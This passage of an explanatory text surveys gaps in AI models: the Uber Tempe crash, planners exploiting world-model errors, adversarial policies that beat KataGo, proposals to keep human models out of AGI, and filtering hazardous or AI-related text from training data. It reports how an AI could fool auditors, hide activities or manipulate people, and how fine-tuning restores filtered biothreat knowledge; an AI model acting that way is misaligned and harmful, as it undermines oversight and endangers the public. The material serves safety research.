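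People can partly make up for this by penalising the agent themselves. The agent learns which visible conditions lead to a penalty and gives up a limited amount of task performance to avoid it. If the delivery robot without a moisture sensor could give up 0.1 points per trip, it could slow down in the entrance hall, which loses 0.04 points, but not everywhere, which loses 0.4. Because this method puts the task first, Saisubramanian and colleagues do not recommend it where safety is critical.

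People can also change the surroundings so that the agent's blind spots do less harm. A hospital might close a corridor to robots while cleaners mop it. The robot still cannot detect water, so the staff are responsible for keeping the robot off the wet floor.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had detected. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a timeline:

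| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
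| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system reported no sensor faults and tracked the woman continuously after first detecting her, but it made mistakes in predicting where she would go. The software based its predictions on an object's past movements and on the usual goal of objects with the same label. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It assigned no usual goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict that they would cross if it kept labelling them as pedestrians long enough to measure their movement. It never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

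The software also discarded an object's past movements whenever its label changed, erasing the evidence that the woman was walking towards the car's lane. Just after a change, the model could not distinguish someone riding a bicycle along the next lane from someone pushing one across the road. This was a blind spot in the formal sense because keeping the same speed is acceptable in the first situation but was fatal in the second. The sensors had supplied the information needed to tell them apart.

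By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, the wrong predictions left the car too little distance to stop. It was travelling at about 20 metres per second and needed about 42 metres to stop, because the software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and could increase its braking only gradually. The woman was about 50 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, but only about 22 metres away when it predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact.

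Limits on the software's actions made matters worse in Tempe, where the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking, to check that the danger was real or let the operator take over. If it could not prevent a collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alarm and slowed down only gradually. Uber had added the delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary, extreme manoeuvres. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. These choices probably made the car's behaviour steadier on ordinary trips.

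The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, not the software. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The contributing factors they listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The software's blind spot was so dangerous partly because Uber relied on one person to make up for it.

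After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past movements when its label changes, and to brake hard even when it cannot prevent a collision. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that Uber then ran a newer version on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that this version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. If the simulation is accurate, the sensor data contained enough information to respond in time. Uber ran the simulation itself, and the report describes no independent check of it. The newer version also included other changes, so the result does not show how much difference the stored movements made.

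## How gaps in a model are exploited

Uber's car in Tempe came across a situation that its model handled badly, without anyone looking for a flaw in its software. Accidents of this kind happen only as often as such situations do. An *exploitable gap*, by contrast, is an error or omission in a model that some search process can find and use. A thorough search can make even a very rare gap come up most of the time.

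Suppose the delivery robot's model has a strange error. For one plan in 1,000, it predicts that the robot will pass straight through a closed door. A robot that chose its plans at random would bump into a door on one trip in 1,000. But a planner compares many plans and keeps the one with the best predicted result, and a plan that ignores doors looks faster than any plan that waits for them. If the planner compares 1,000 random plans, the chance that at least one of them contains the error is

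1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 5,000 plans, the chance is more than 99%. The robot's own planner does the searching here, but an opponent who studies the robot could do it too.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A planner favours errors even if its model has no dramatic flaw. Suppose all plans are equally good, and the model's estimates of their value are right on average but err independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate is then simply the one with the luckiest error. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average size of the largest of n such errors:

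(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

| Plans compared | How much the planner overrates its choice, if all plans are equally good | Chance of finding a plan with the door error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 3.68 | 99% |

Decision analysts call this effect the *optimizer's curse*. In a correction to their paper on it, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the expected overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. For example, if the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the planner overestimates the best-looking of 1,000 plans by about 2.29 instead of 3.24.

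That plan is also actually better than average, by the same 2.29. The best-looking of 10 plans is better than average by only 1.09, so the longer search still finds a better plan, even though the result falls further short of the estimate. The door error is different because a few plans are overrated so much that they score higher than every sound plan. The longer the planner searches, the more likely it is to choose one of them, so more search can make the real result worse.

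### Tricks that work only in a simulator

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, observed an agent finding errors of this second kind. The agent played the fireball-dodging game that Tang and colleagues later used to test their agents. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and the pass mark is again 750.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random moves and trained two networks on them. One compresses each image into 64 numbers. The other, with about 1.7 million parameters, predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the agent dies. The second network can simulate the game by taking its own predictions as input. A controller with 1,088 parameters then learned to play entirely inside this simulation.

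In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it vanish. This is impossible in the real game, but the simulator was only approximate and could not even keep track of the number of monsters. Such tricks were easier to find because the controller also received the simulator's internal state, much as if a player could read the game's memory.

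The remedy was noise. The simulator predicts a probability distribution over possible next frames and draws one at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tried it in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
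| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |

The two controllers with almost perfect simulated scores did no better in the real game than random moves. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulator produced only futures in which no monster fires, whatever the agent does. The controller could score well there without any trick, because the simulator left out the danger the agent had to avoid in the real game.

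Higher temperatures brought the fireballs back and made their paths less regular than in the real game. Tricks that depend on one exact response from the simulator then often fail, while ordinary dodging still works. At a temperature of 1.30, the simulated game became too hard for the controller to learn well from, although the controller's scores in the real game varied less.

Adding noise improved the agent even though it made the simulator less realistic. However, Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by playing the real game, since going by simulated scores would have led them to choose 0.10.

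### Can a simplified model avoid this?

A designer might hope for a model that is merely vague. It would rate some policies as equally good when they aren't, but never prefer the worse of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines this hope. Let J(π) be the total reward a policy π earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. A model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

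J(π) > J(π′) in the real world, but J(π′) > J(π) in the model

The paper proves that the hope fails when the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, such as all those whose rule may change over time. If some policies really are better than others and the model does not rate them all equally, it must either rank every pair correctly or put at least one pair in the wrong order. A model that omits floor colour can rank every pair correctly in the robot's first task, as long as the policies being compared ignore colour too.

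The theorem does not quantify the harm from ranking two policies in the wrong order. The two policies may be almost equally good, or the planner may never compare them. The paper therefore also defines a relaxed kind of exploitation and derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while still avoiding it. The paper also gives a counterexample in which exploitation is unavoidable even when the agent is restricted to a short list of policies.

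### Planners and current world models

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested whether planners still exploit learned world models. They ran a common planning method on three models released by other groups. In each round, the planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, and samples the next round from around those 30. After every round, the researchers carried out the current plan in the real environment, meaning the computer simulation that the model was meant to predict.

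In a task called Wall, an agent must reach a goal through a door between two rooms. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's predicted results kept improving. The planner's plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved at some point. On average, 85% of the predicted difference between two candidate plans was real after 10 rounds, but only 44% was real after 20.

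Wall was one of the worst cases. Of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model therefore predicted half the actual movement for each action, and the planner chose actions that were too large. The model had passed the usual accuracy check on held-out data. After the researchers corrected the labels and retrained the model, the success rate rose to 82%.

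*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) attributes such failures to planners proposing actions unlike any in the training data, which lead the model into regions its training barely covered. Its remedy is to retrain the model on the planner's own trajectories. Other methods penalise plans that stray from the training data. But when Tian and colleagues kept every action within the range of the training data, the planner still failed 37% of the problems it had previously solved in Wall. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, the figure stayed at 16%. Some of the bad plans combined ordinary actions in a sequence whose outcome the model mispredicted.

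The model's predicted results also distinguished plans that would fail from plans that would succeed only about as well as a coin toss. Adding a small network worked better. It takes two successive predicted states and estimates what actions would lead from one to the other. If the plan contains different actions, the planner lowers the plan's score. This raised the success rate in Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model, though success fell in some tasks where the planner had few such failures.

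Exploitation is less of a problem when an agent plans briefly, acts, looks at the result and plans again. In the standard version of Wall, the planner, which stops after 10 rounds and gets a second attempt, succeeds 88% of the time without any repair. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual rewards when an agent swings up a jointed pendulum, probably because the agent looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. *RENEW* (2026) nevertheless calls exploitation the central vulnerability of agents that learn inside a model.

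### A strong Go program that loses to weak play

An outside opponent can search for gaps too. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program looks ahead by trying sequences of moves.

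Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network for its output in any position, but could not see the network's parameters.

The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attack took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against early passing, and the attack lost all its next 1,000 games.

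They trained a new attacker against this protected version, with about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. These are its results against the ordinary version of KataGo, where "visits" measure how much the program looks ahead before each move:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
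| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Looking ahead helps, but not enough to be a practical defence, because at 10 million visits KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The attacker loses at Go to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned its strategy from its games and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

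### What KataGo failed to represent

KataGo receives the position of every stone, so nothing on the board is hidden from it. It looks ahead using the exact rules, so it makes no mistakes about what position follows from a move. The gap is in its learned evaluation of those positions. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

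David Wu, who developed KataGo, has suggested how this could happen. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to count the empty points around it. It may do this by passing running totals from stone to neighbouring stone. This works for a group with branches and ends, but in a large ring the totals can circulate and count the same points again, so the group looks safer than it is. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone and found clear differences deep in the network when that stone closed the ring, which supports the idea that the ring matters.

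Wu estimated that large rings of the relevant kind arise in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games. A program that learns by playing against itself would therefore rarely lose because of them, but the attacker created them in nearly every game.

### Three attempts at a defence

Wu began starting a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. By May 2023, a new version of KataGo using only 32 visits won all 50 games against the original attacker. After further training, though, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 visits.

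Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. The other replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a *vision transformer*, a design that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They then trained new attackers against each:

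| Defender | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers that won 81% and 42% of games are different programs. The one that won 81% needed less than 5% of the defender's training compute, but it won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. The defences therefore made attacks harder but did not prevent them.

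All the attackers in the table still used rings. The rings differed in size, position and contents, in ways that hardly matter to a human defender, but a program trained against one kind could lose to another. The vision transformer's failure makes it less likely that convolution alone causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, because a program that plays only against itself never faces an opponent with different strategies.

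Researchers also found an attack that doesn't use rings of stones, which won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when it searched with 512 visits per move. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, so here too the program received the information but misused it.

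Go is an easy case for a defender in some respects, because an attacker has a limited number of legal moves and both players train for a contest. But a delivery robot has to cope with anything people can do in a corridor.

### Is a smaller model easier to exploit?

A smaller model leaves out more. If the delivery robot doesn't represent water, someone can make it slip by pouring water on the floor. But an opponent can also manipulate any input the robot does use. For example, someone could cover the corridor with a shiny film that a sensor mistakes for water, which would delay every delivery by a robot that slows down for wet floors but wouldn't affect one that ignores water.

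A smaller model also leaves fewer cases to check. A tester can check all four combinations of door and person that the simplest robot can observe, whereas Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. But none of the four cases includes the floor, so to find out whether the robot could slip, the tester has to compare the robot's model with a fuller one or run the robot in the real corridor.

An agent is easier to plan against when its actions are easy to predict. Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 15% of games against KataGo with 8 visits when it predicted KataGo's moves roughly, and 88% when it simulated KataGo's look-ahead exactly. The second attacker gained nothing from exact simulation in the tests where this was feasible. Still, a robot's high action predictability can help someone misuse it as well as help a porter.

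Experiments support the point about inputs more than the point about omissions. Eysenbach and colleagues found that their compressed agents coped better with deliberately altered observations, but did not test whether an opponent could exploit the omission of a subject from a model.

The other experiments don't isolate the effect of size either. *Dream-MPC* describes exploitation as a problem of models with high capacity, which would be a disadvantage of large networks, but its test found little exploitation and did not compare sizes. In Tian and colleagues' results, the share of solved problems lost with a single model ranged from 7% to 47%, depending on the task and the planner. In the Wall task, the most damaging error came from wrong labels for the agent's own position, which even the smallest model for that task would have to include.

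## Leaving whole subjects out of a model

Some researchers propose leaving whole subjects out of a very capable agent's model, even if knowing them would help with its task. They worry more about what such an agent could do with its knowledge than about opponents exploiting what it doesn't know. For example, an agent that knows nothing about human psychology would find it hard to deceive its users.

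### Limited AGI and the behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, described the general idea in *Limited AGI*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can learn about as wide a range of subjects as people can. An AGI that carries out only tasks of limited scope may need only limited knowledge and physical power, which could make it safer than one that acts for its own purposes.

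Yudkowsky's principle is "don't run the search", rather than "make sure the search returns the correct answer". When the delivery robot comes to a locked door, it could compare every plan that would get it through, including tricking a nurse into lending it her pass, and rely on its goals to reject the tricks. Under Yudkowsky's principle, the designers would build a robot that never considers how to influence a nurse. That robot could not choose to trick her, however attractive the plan would have looked, because it would never generate the plan.

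He also points out that this is hard because extra knowledge and resources help with almost any goal. A capable agent would therefore have a reason to acquire them in many kinds of situations, and the designers would have to prevent it in each one. A general learner also uses the same machinery to think about cars and planes, so a designer cannot simply weaken one of those abilities.

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* applies the idea to minds. A genie, in this literature, is an AI that carries out a series of limited orders. A behaviorist genie may model material objects and technology in any detail, but may model minds only in ways its designers have approved. The restriction covers the minds of its users, its programmers and other AIs, and to some extent its own. The hope is that such an agent could not manipulate its programmers and would find it harder to improve its own design, but could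 still do important engineering.

To enforce this limit, the designers would need to reliably detect when the agent is modelling a human, including when it models something that humans partly affect. In a hospital, humans affect nearly everything, even the position of a door. Alternatively, people could approve each new subject before the agent studies it, but if the agent requested one new subject a second, they would have to make 86,400 decisions a day.

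A commenter on the entry doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also argues that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble some other way. Keeping the AI ignorant might limit the damage in the meantime, but would not fix the fault.

### Facts, concepts and inference

What it takes to keep an agent ignorant depends on what it lacks:

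| What is missing | Example | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The robot knows about water but not that the entrance hall is wet today | A message from a cleaner |
| A concept | The robot's model has no variable for water | Training on examples of wet floors |
| The ability to infer the fact or concept | The robot cannot learn anything from the way its wheels slip | Better evidence or a more capable learner |

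A robot that has the concept "wet" can use a cleaner's message that the floor is wet at once, while a robot without the concept may only learn a rough substitute for it from wheel slip. Designers who want an agent to stay ignorant of a subject therefore also have to prevent it from making such inferences. This becomes harder as the agent becomes more capable, because almost any two subjects have some connection that a good enough reasoner could use.

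### Independent audits

In 2019, two AI safety researchers, Kumar and Garrabrant, set out the case for avoiding models of people in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They distinguish what people actually want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to evaluate things, such as giving approval after a quick look. A human model, in their sense, captures the procedures. Their main argument has four steps:

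1. People check a system's work using their own judgement, which sometimes approves of bad work.
2. A system that models people can learn what they will approve of, as well as what is good.
3. Where the two differ, the system may favour work that people will approve of.
4. Approval is therefore weaker evidence of good work if the system models people.

Their example is an AGI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first test it in isolation on data from an invented city, then on data from stranger ones. The designs look reasonable, and the AGI supplies arguments and measurements to support them. The developers must then decide whether to trust it with the real city.

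Suppose, for illustration, that the auditors approve 90% of an AGI's good designs. If the AGI knows nothing about the auditors, they also approve 20% of its bad designs, but if it can predict what they will like, that figure rises to 80%.

| AGI | Good designs | Designs approved | Approved designs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human model | 50% | 55% | 82% |
| Human model | 50% | 85% | 53% |
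| No human model, better designer | 80% | 76% | 95% |
| Human model, better designer | 80% | 88% | 82% |

If half of all designs are good, approval raises the auditors' confidence in a design from 50% to 82% when the AGI has no model of humans, but only to 53% when it has one. A model of humans makes the audit less independent because it increases the mutual information between the AGI's designs and the auditors' judgement.

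A possible reply, shown in the last row, is that an AGI that understands people also knows more about how they travel, which should improve its designs. If this raises the share of good designs from 50% to 80%, its approved designs are as reliable as those of the AGI in the first row. However, the human model also makes the outcome harder to predict from an audit. Auditors would struggle to tell whether the designs had improved, because the approval rate is 85% for the worse designer and 88% for the better one. Without a human model, it rises from 55% to 76%.

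Removing the human model does not make an audit fully independent either. When auditors reject a design, the developers revise the AGI and try again, which also selects for designs that fool the auditors. If an AGI without a human model produced only bad designs, the auditors would have a 67% chance of approving at least one of the first five. Kumar and Garrabrant worry less about this because developers revise a system far less often than the system searches through possible designs.

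### Bugs and manipulation

Another argument for avoiding human models is that they can make mistakes in building the system more dangerous. If a programming error reverses the sign of an agent's goal, an agent designed to solve puzzles will fail to solve them, but an agent that represents what people want may pursue whatever people most want to avoid. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that human models make the worst outcomes more likely, because those outcomes depend on information about people.

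A good psychological model would also help an agent hide its activities, predict which loopholes people will overlook, and manipulate people directly. Even an agent that correctly represents people's values could cause harm if its security is poor, because others could coerce it by threatening what those people value.

Kumar and Garrabrant also raise two concerns that are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might have experiences that matter morally. And because people pursue goals, a model that predicts them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, although Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk only slightly.

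An agent with a model of humans has the means to manipulate them, though none of this shows that it will. Its users therefore depend more heavily on its goals being right and its code having no serious errors.

### Why people are hard to leave out

The plan is difficult, according to the same essay, because an agent may learn about people from its tasks even if its designers never mention them. Nobody can design a transit system for people without representing at least where they live and when they travel. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who made them.

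If the agent cannot work out what people want, someone has to specify the task in full, and such specifications usually omit something. For example, a driverless car with no model of people cannot work out that pedestrians would mind being splashed.

The best method for some tasks may also involve copying human thinking, and the copy would contain information about human preferences that is hard to separate out. In other tasks, an agent already needs an accurate model of whatever its goals involve, including people, to achieve many of those goals.

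Kumar and Garrabrant think that developers should decide early whether to model people very well or not at all. A crude human model might be the worst choice, since it could predict an auditor's approval without being good enough to serve what the auditor wants.

### STEM AI and the question of oversight

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, described a more specific proposal, *STEM AI*, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure that it was not modeling anything else. The system might then make scientific discoveries without having learned enough about people to trick them.

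Narrow systems of this kind already exist, such as Go programs that learn without any human games and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But KataGo's losses show that people may be able to exploit a program that has learned nothing about them. It is also unclear whether a system could learn to do science in general without learning from people how to reason.

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a conversation about this between Scott Garrabrant and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models was now that doing so makes a system easier to oversee. He thought researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he had much less hope that they could distinguish a system thinking about people to help them from one thinking about people to manipulate them. A complete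 ban on thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He also argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether people train it. A physics system can learn from human feedback without learning much about humans, while a marketing system has to learn about them no matter how its developers train it.

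During the conversation, Shah accepted the qualification that feedback may contain little information about the people giving it if they judge only a system's results, and more if they also judge its reasoning. He guessed that judging the reasoning as well could increase the human information in a physics system tenfold, a number he admitted to making up, and in a marketing system by about 1%.

This creates a dilemma for STEM AI. Feedback on reasoning lets people correct a system that reaches good answers in a dangerous way. Without it, the system has to find its own ways of reasoning, which people may be unable to understand. Garrabrant agreed that this was a real risk but was unsure whether it was larger than the risk from human models.

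Shah also doubted that the ignorance would last. A system somewhat more intelligent than people probably could not deceive them if it had never learned about them. But a vastly more intelligent system, if it had goals, would have a reason to learn about the outside world, and might learn about people very quickly. It would initially lack facts and perhaps concepts, but it would be able to acquire them. Both men considered STEM AI unlikely to work. Shah thought improving oversight was far more promising, while Garrabrant wanted researchers to study both approaches because neither satisfied him.

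### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

Developers can try to keep a subject out of a language model by removing text about it before training. The network then never learns the subject, so they don't need to find a module that contains it. The filters may be broad. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information, but leaves filters designed for individual harms to future work.

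In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a filter designed to remove text related to one subject, biological threats. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments), and filtered the training data for some of the models.

A quick search flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training. The strongest filter removed all flagged documents. For the last stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep. This reduced the share removed from that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

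The researchers tested the filtered models on harmless questions that models with dangerous knowledge tend to answer correctly. Models can guess many of the answers, and always choosing the longest option on the original test gives 46% accuracy. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

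The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by *fine-tuning*, or continuing to train a finished model on new text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly disabled *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material.

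These 300 million tokens equal about 0.06% of the amount of text used in the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They think good training text would be harder to obtain. The collection they used, together with related collections and tests, cost its creators more than $200,000. A better attack might also recover more than theirs did.

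### When someone supplies the missing fact

Filtering was a much weaker safeguard when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models performed well when they could read the abstract, because they had learned enough of the surrounding concepts to use the facts it supplied.

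An agent that can search the web could therefore find what its developers removed. The researchers note that a user with the same search tool could find it too, so the model might add little to the danger. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the weakness may even be useful, because the developer could give trusted users a version connected to a database of the missing facts and withhold the database from everyone else.

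Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstract. A model with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either alone, but no model resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it and also supplied the abstract.

A model that scores no better than chance evidently cannot work out the answers from what it still knows, but the experiment tested only small models with limited training. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, which the filter is meant to keep.

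### Why a model may need the concept of toxicity

Removing text from training data can backfire if developers want a model to recognise something and avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied toxic language, such as insults and slurs, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They expected a model that had rarely seen toxic text to represent toxicity poorly, which would make toxicity hard to suppress without damaging the model's other abilities.

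Their explanation starts from the fact that a network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions. It represents each feature as a direction, and some of these directions have to overlap. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, its *entanglement* is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other features j

This is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with another or is its exact opposite. With N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the largest entanglement must be at least

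√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

If a network represents three features as directions in two dimensions, at least two of them must overlap with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.5 or more. If a developer changes the network's activity along one direction, every feature that overlaps with it changes too. In a very small network with 12 features and four dimensions, features that were rare in training were more entangled than the others. The difference shrank as the researchers added more examples of the rare features.

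Li and colleagues then trained language models with about a billion parameters on the same clean text, plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. They used steering, which shifts the activity of selected parts of the network away from toxicity while the model writes. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The first number in each cell is toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. The number in brackets is the model's error in predicting ordinary text, which rises when steering damages its other abilities.

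| Treatment | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| DPO | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

Without steering, the model whose training data included toxic text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model and lost much less of its general ability. Strong steering made it the least toxic of all but reduced its general ability the most. When toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered clean model.

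Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples benefited much less from the toxic text, with toxicity falling only from 39.3 to 37.6. The models were also small, and the researchers trained each version only twice. Still, the result suggests that a safeguard may depend on the concept that a filter removes, because a model with a poor concept of toxicity may be unable to avoid producing toxic text.

The two studies are compatible. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in only a few documents, such as scientific facts, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. A model does not need any particular knowledge to be rude. When they tested another group's models, filtering out toxic text did not consistently make the models harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour.

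### Filtering out text about AI

The text used to train language models also contains a lot about AI, including stories in which it turns against people. If a model learns from these how an AI is supposed to behave, removing them might make it safer. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the first on ordinary text. For the second, they removed 9.3% of the main training data, which included most text about AI and text that described other intelligent non-human characters negatively. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, in which AIs behave badly for one model and well for the other.

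The researchers then gave the models thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the *misaligned* action, which goes against what its developers or users intend. The artificial documents described situations like those in the first set of questions, but not those in the second.

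| Training text | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering changed a tendency here, which complicates the distinction between knowledge and tendencies. But adding good examples worked much better, and doing both was little better than adding the examples alone. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, so they teach the model about the danger as well as the right response. The filtered model's training data probably contained very little about such choices.

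The choices also became easier to predict. An observer who knows only the overall rate on the first set has 0.99 bits of uncertainty about a choice by the ordinary model, 0.89 bits with filtering and 0.44 bits with good examples. In this experiment, adding information about a subject made choices easier to predict than removing the subject did.

Some of the advantage lasted after further training to make the models helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on examples of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one after the further training. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, much as Li and colleagues found with toxicity.

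Choosing between two written options is much easier than acting safely over a long task, and these models were too weak for the researchers to test them on long tasks. The researchers also trained each version only once, and the later safety training focused on misuse by people instead of misbehaviour by the AI. Adding good examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, while filtering lowered them by one.

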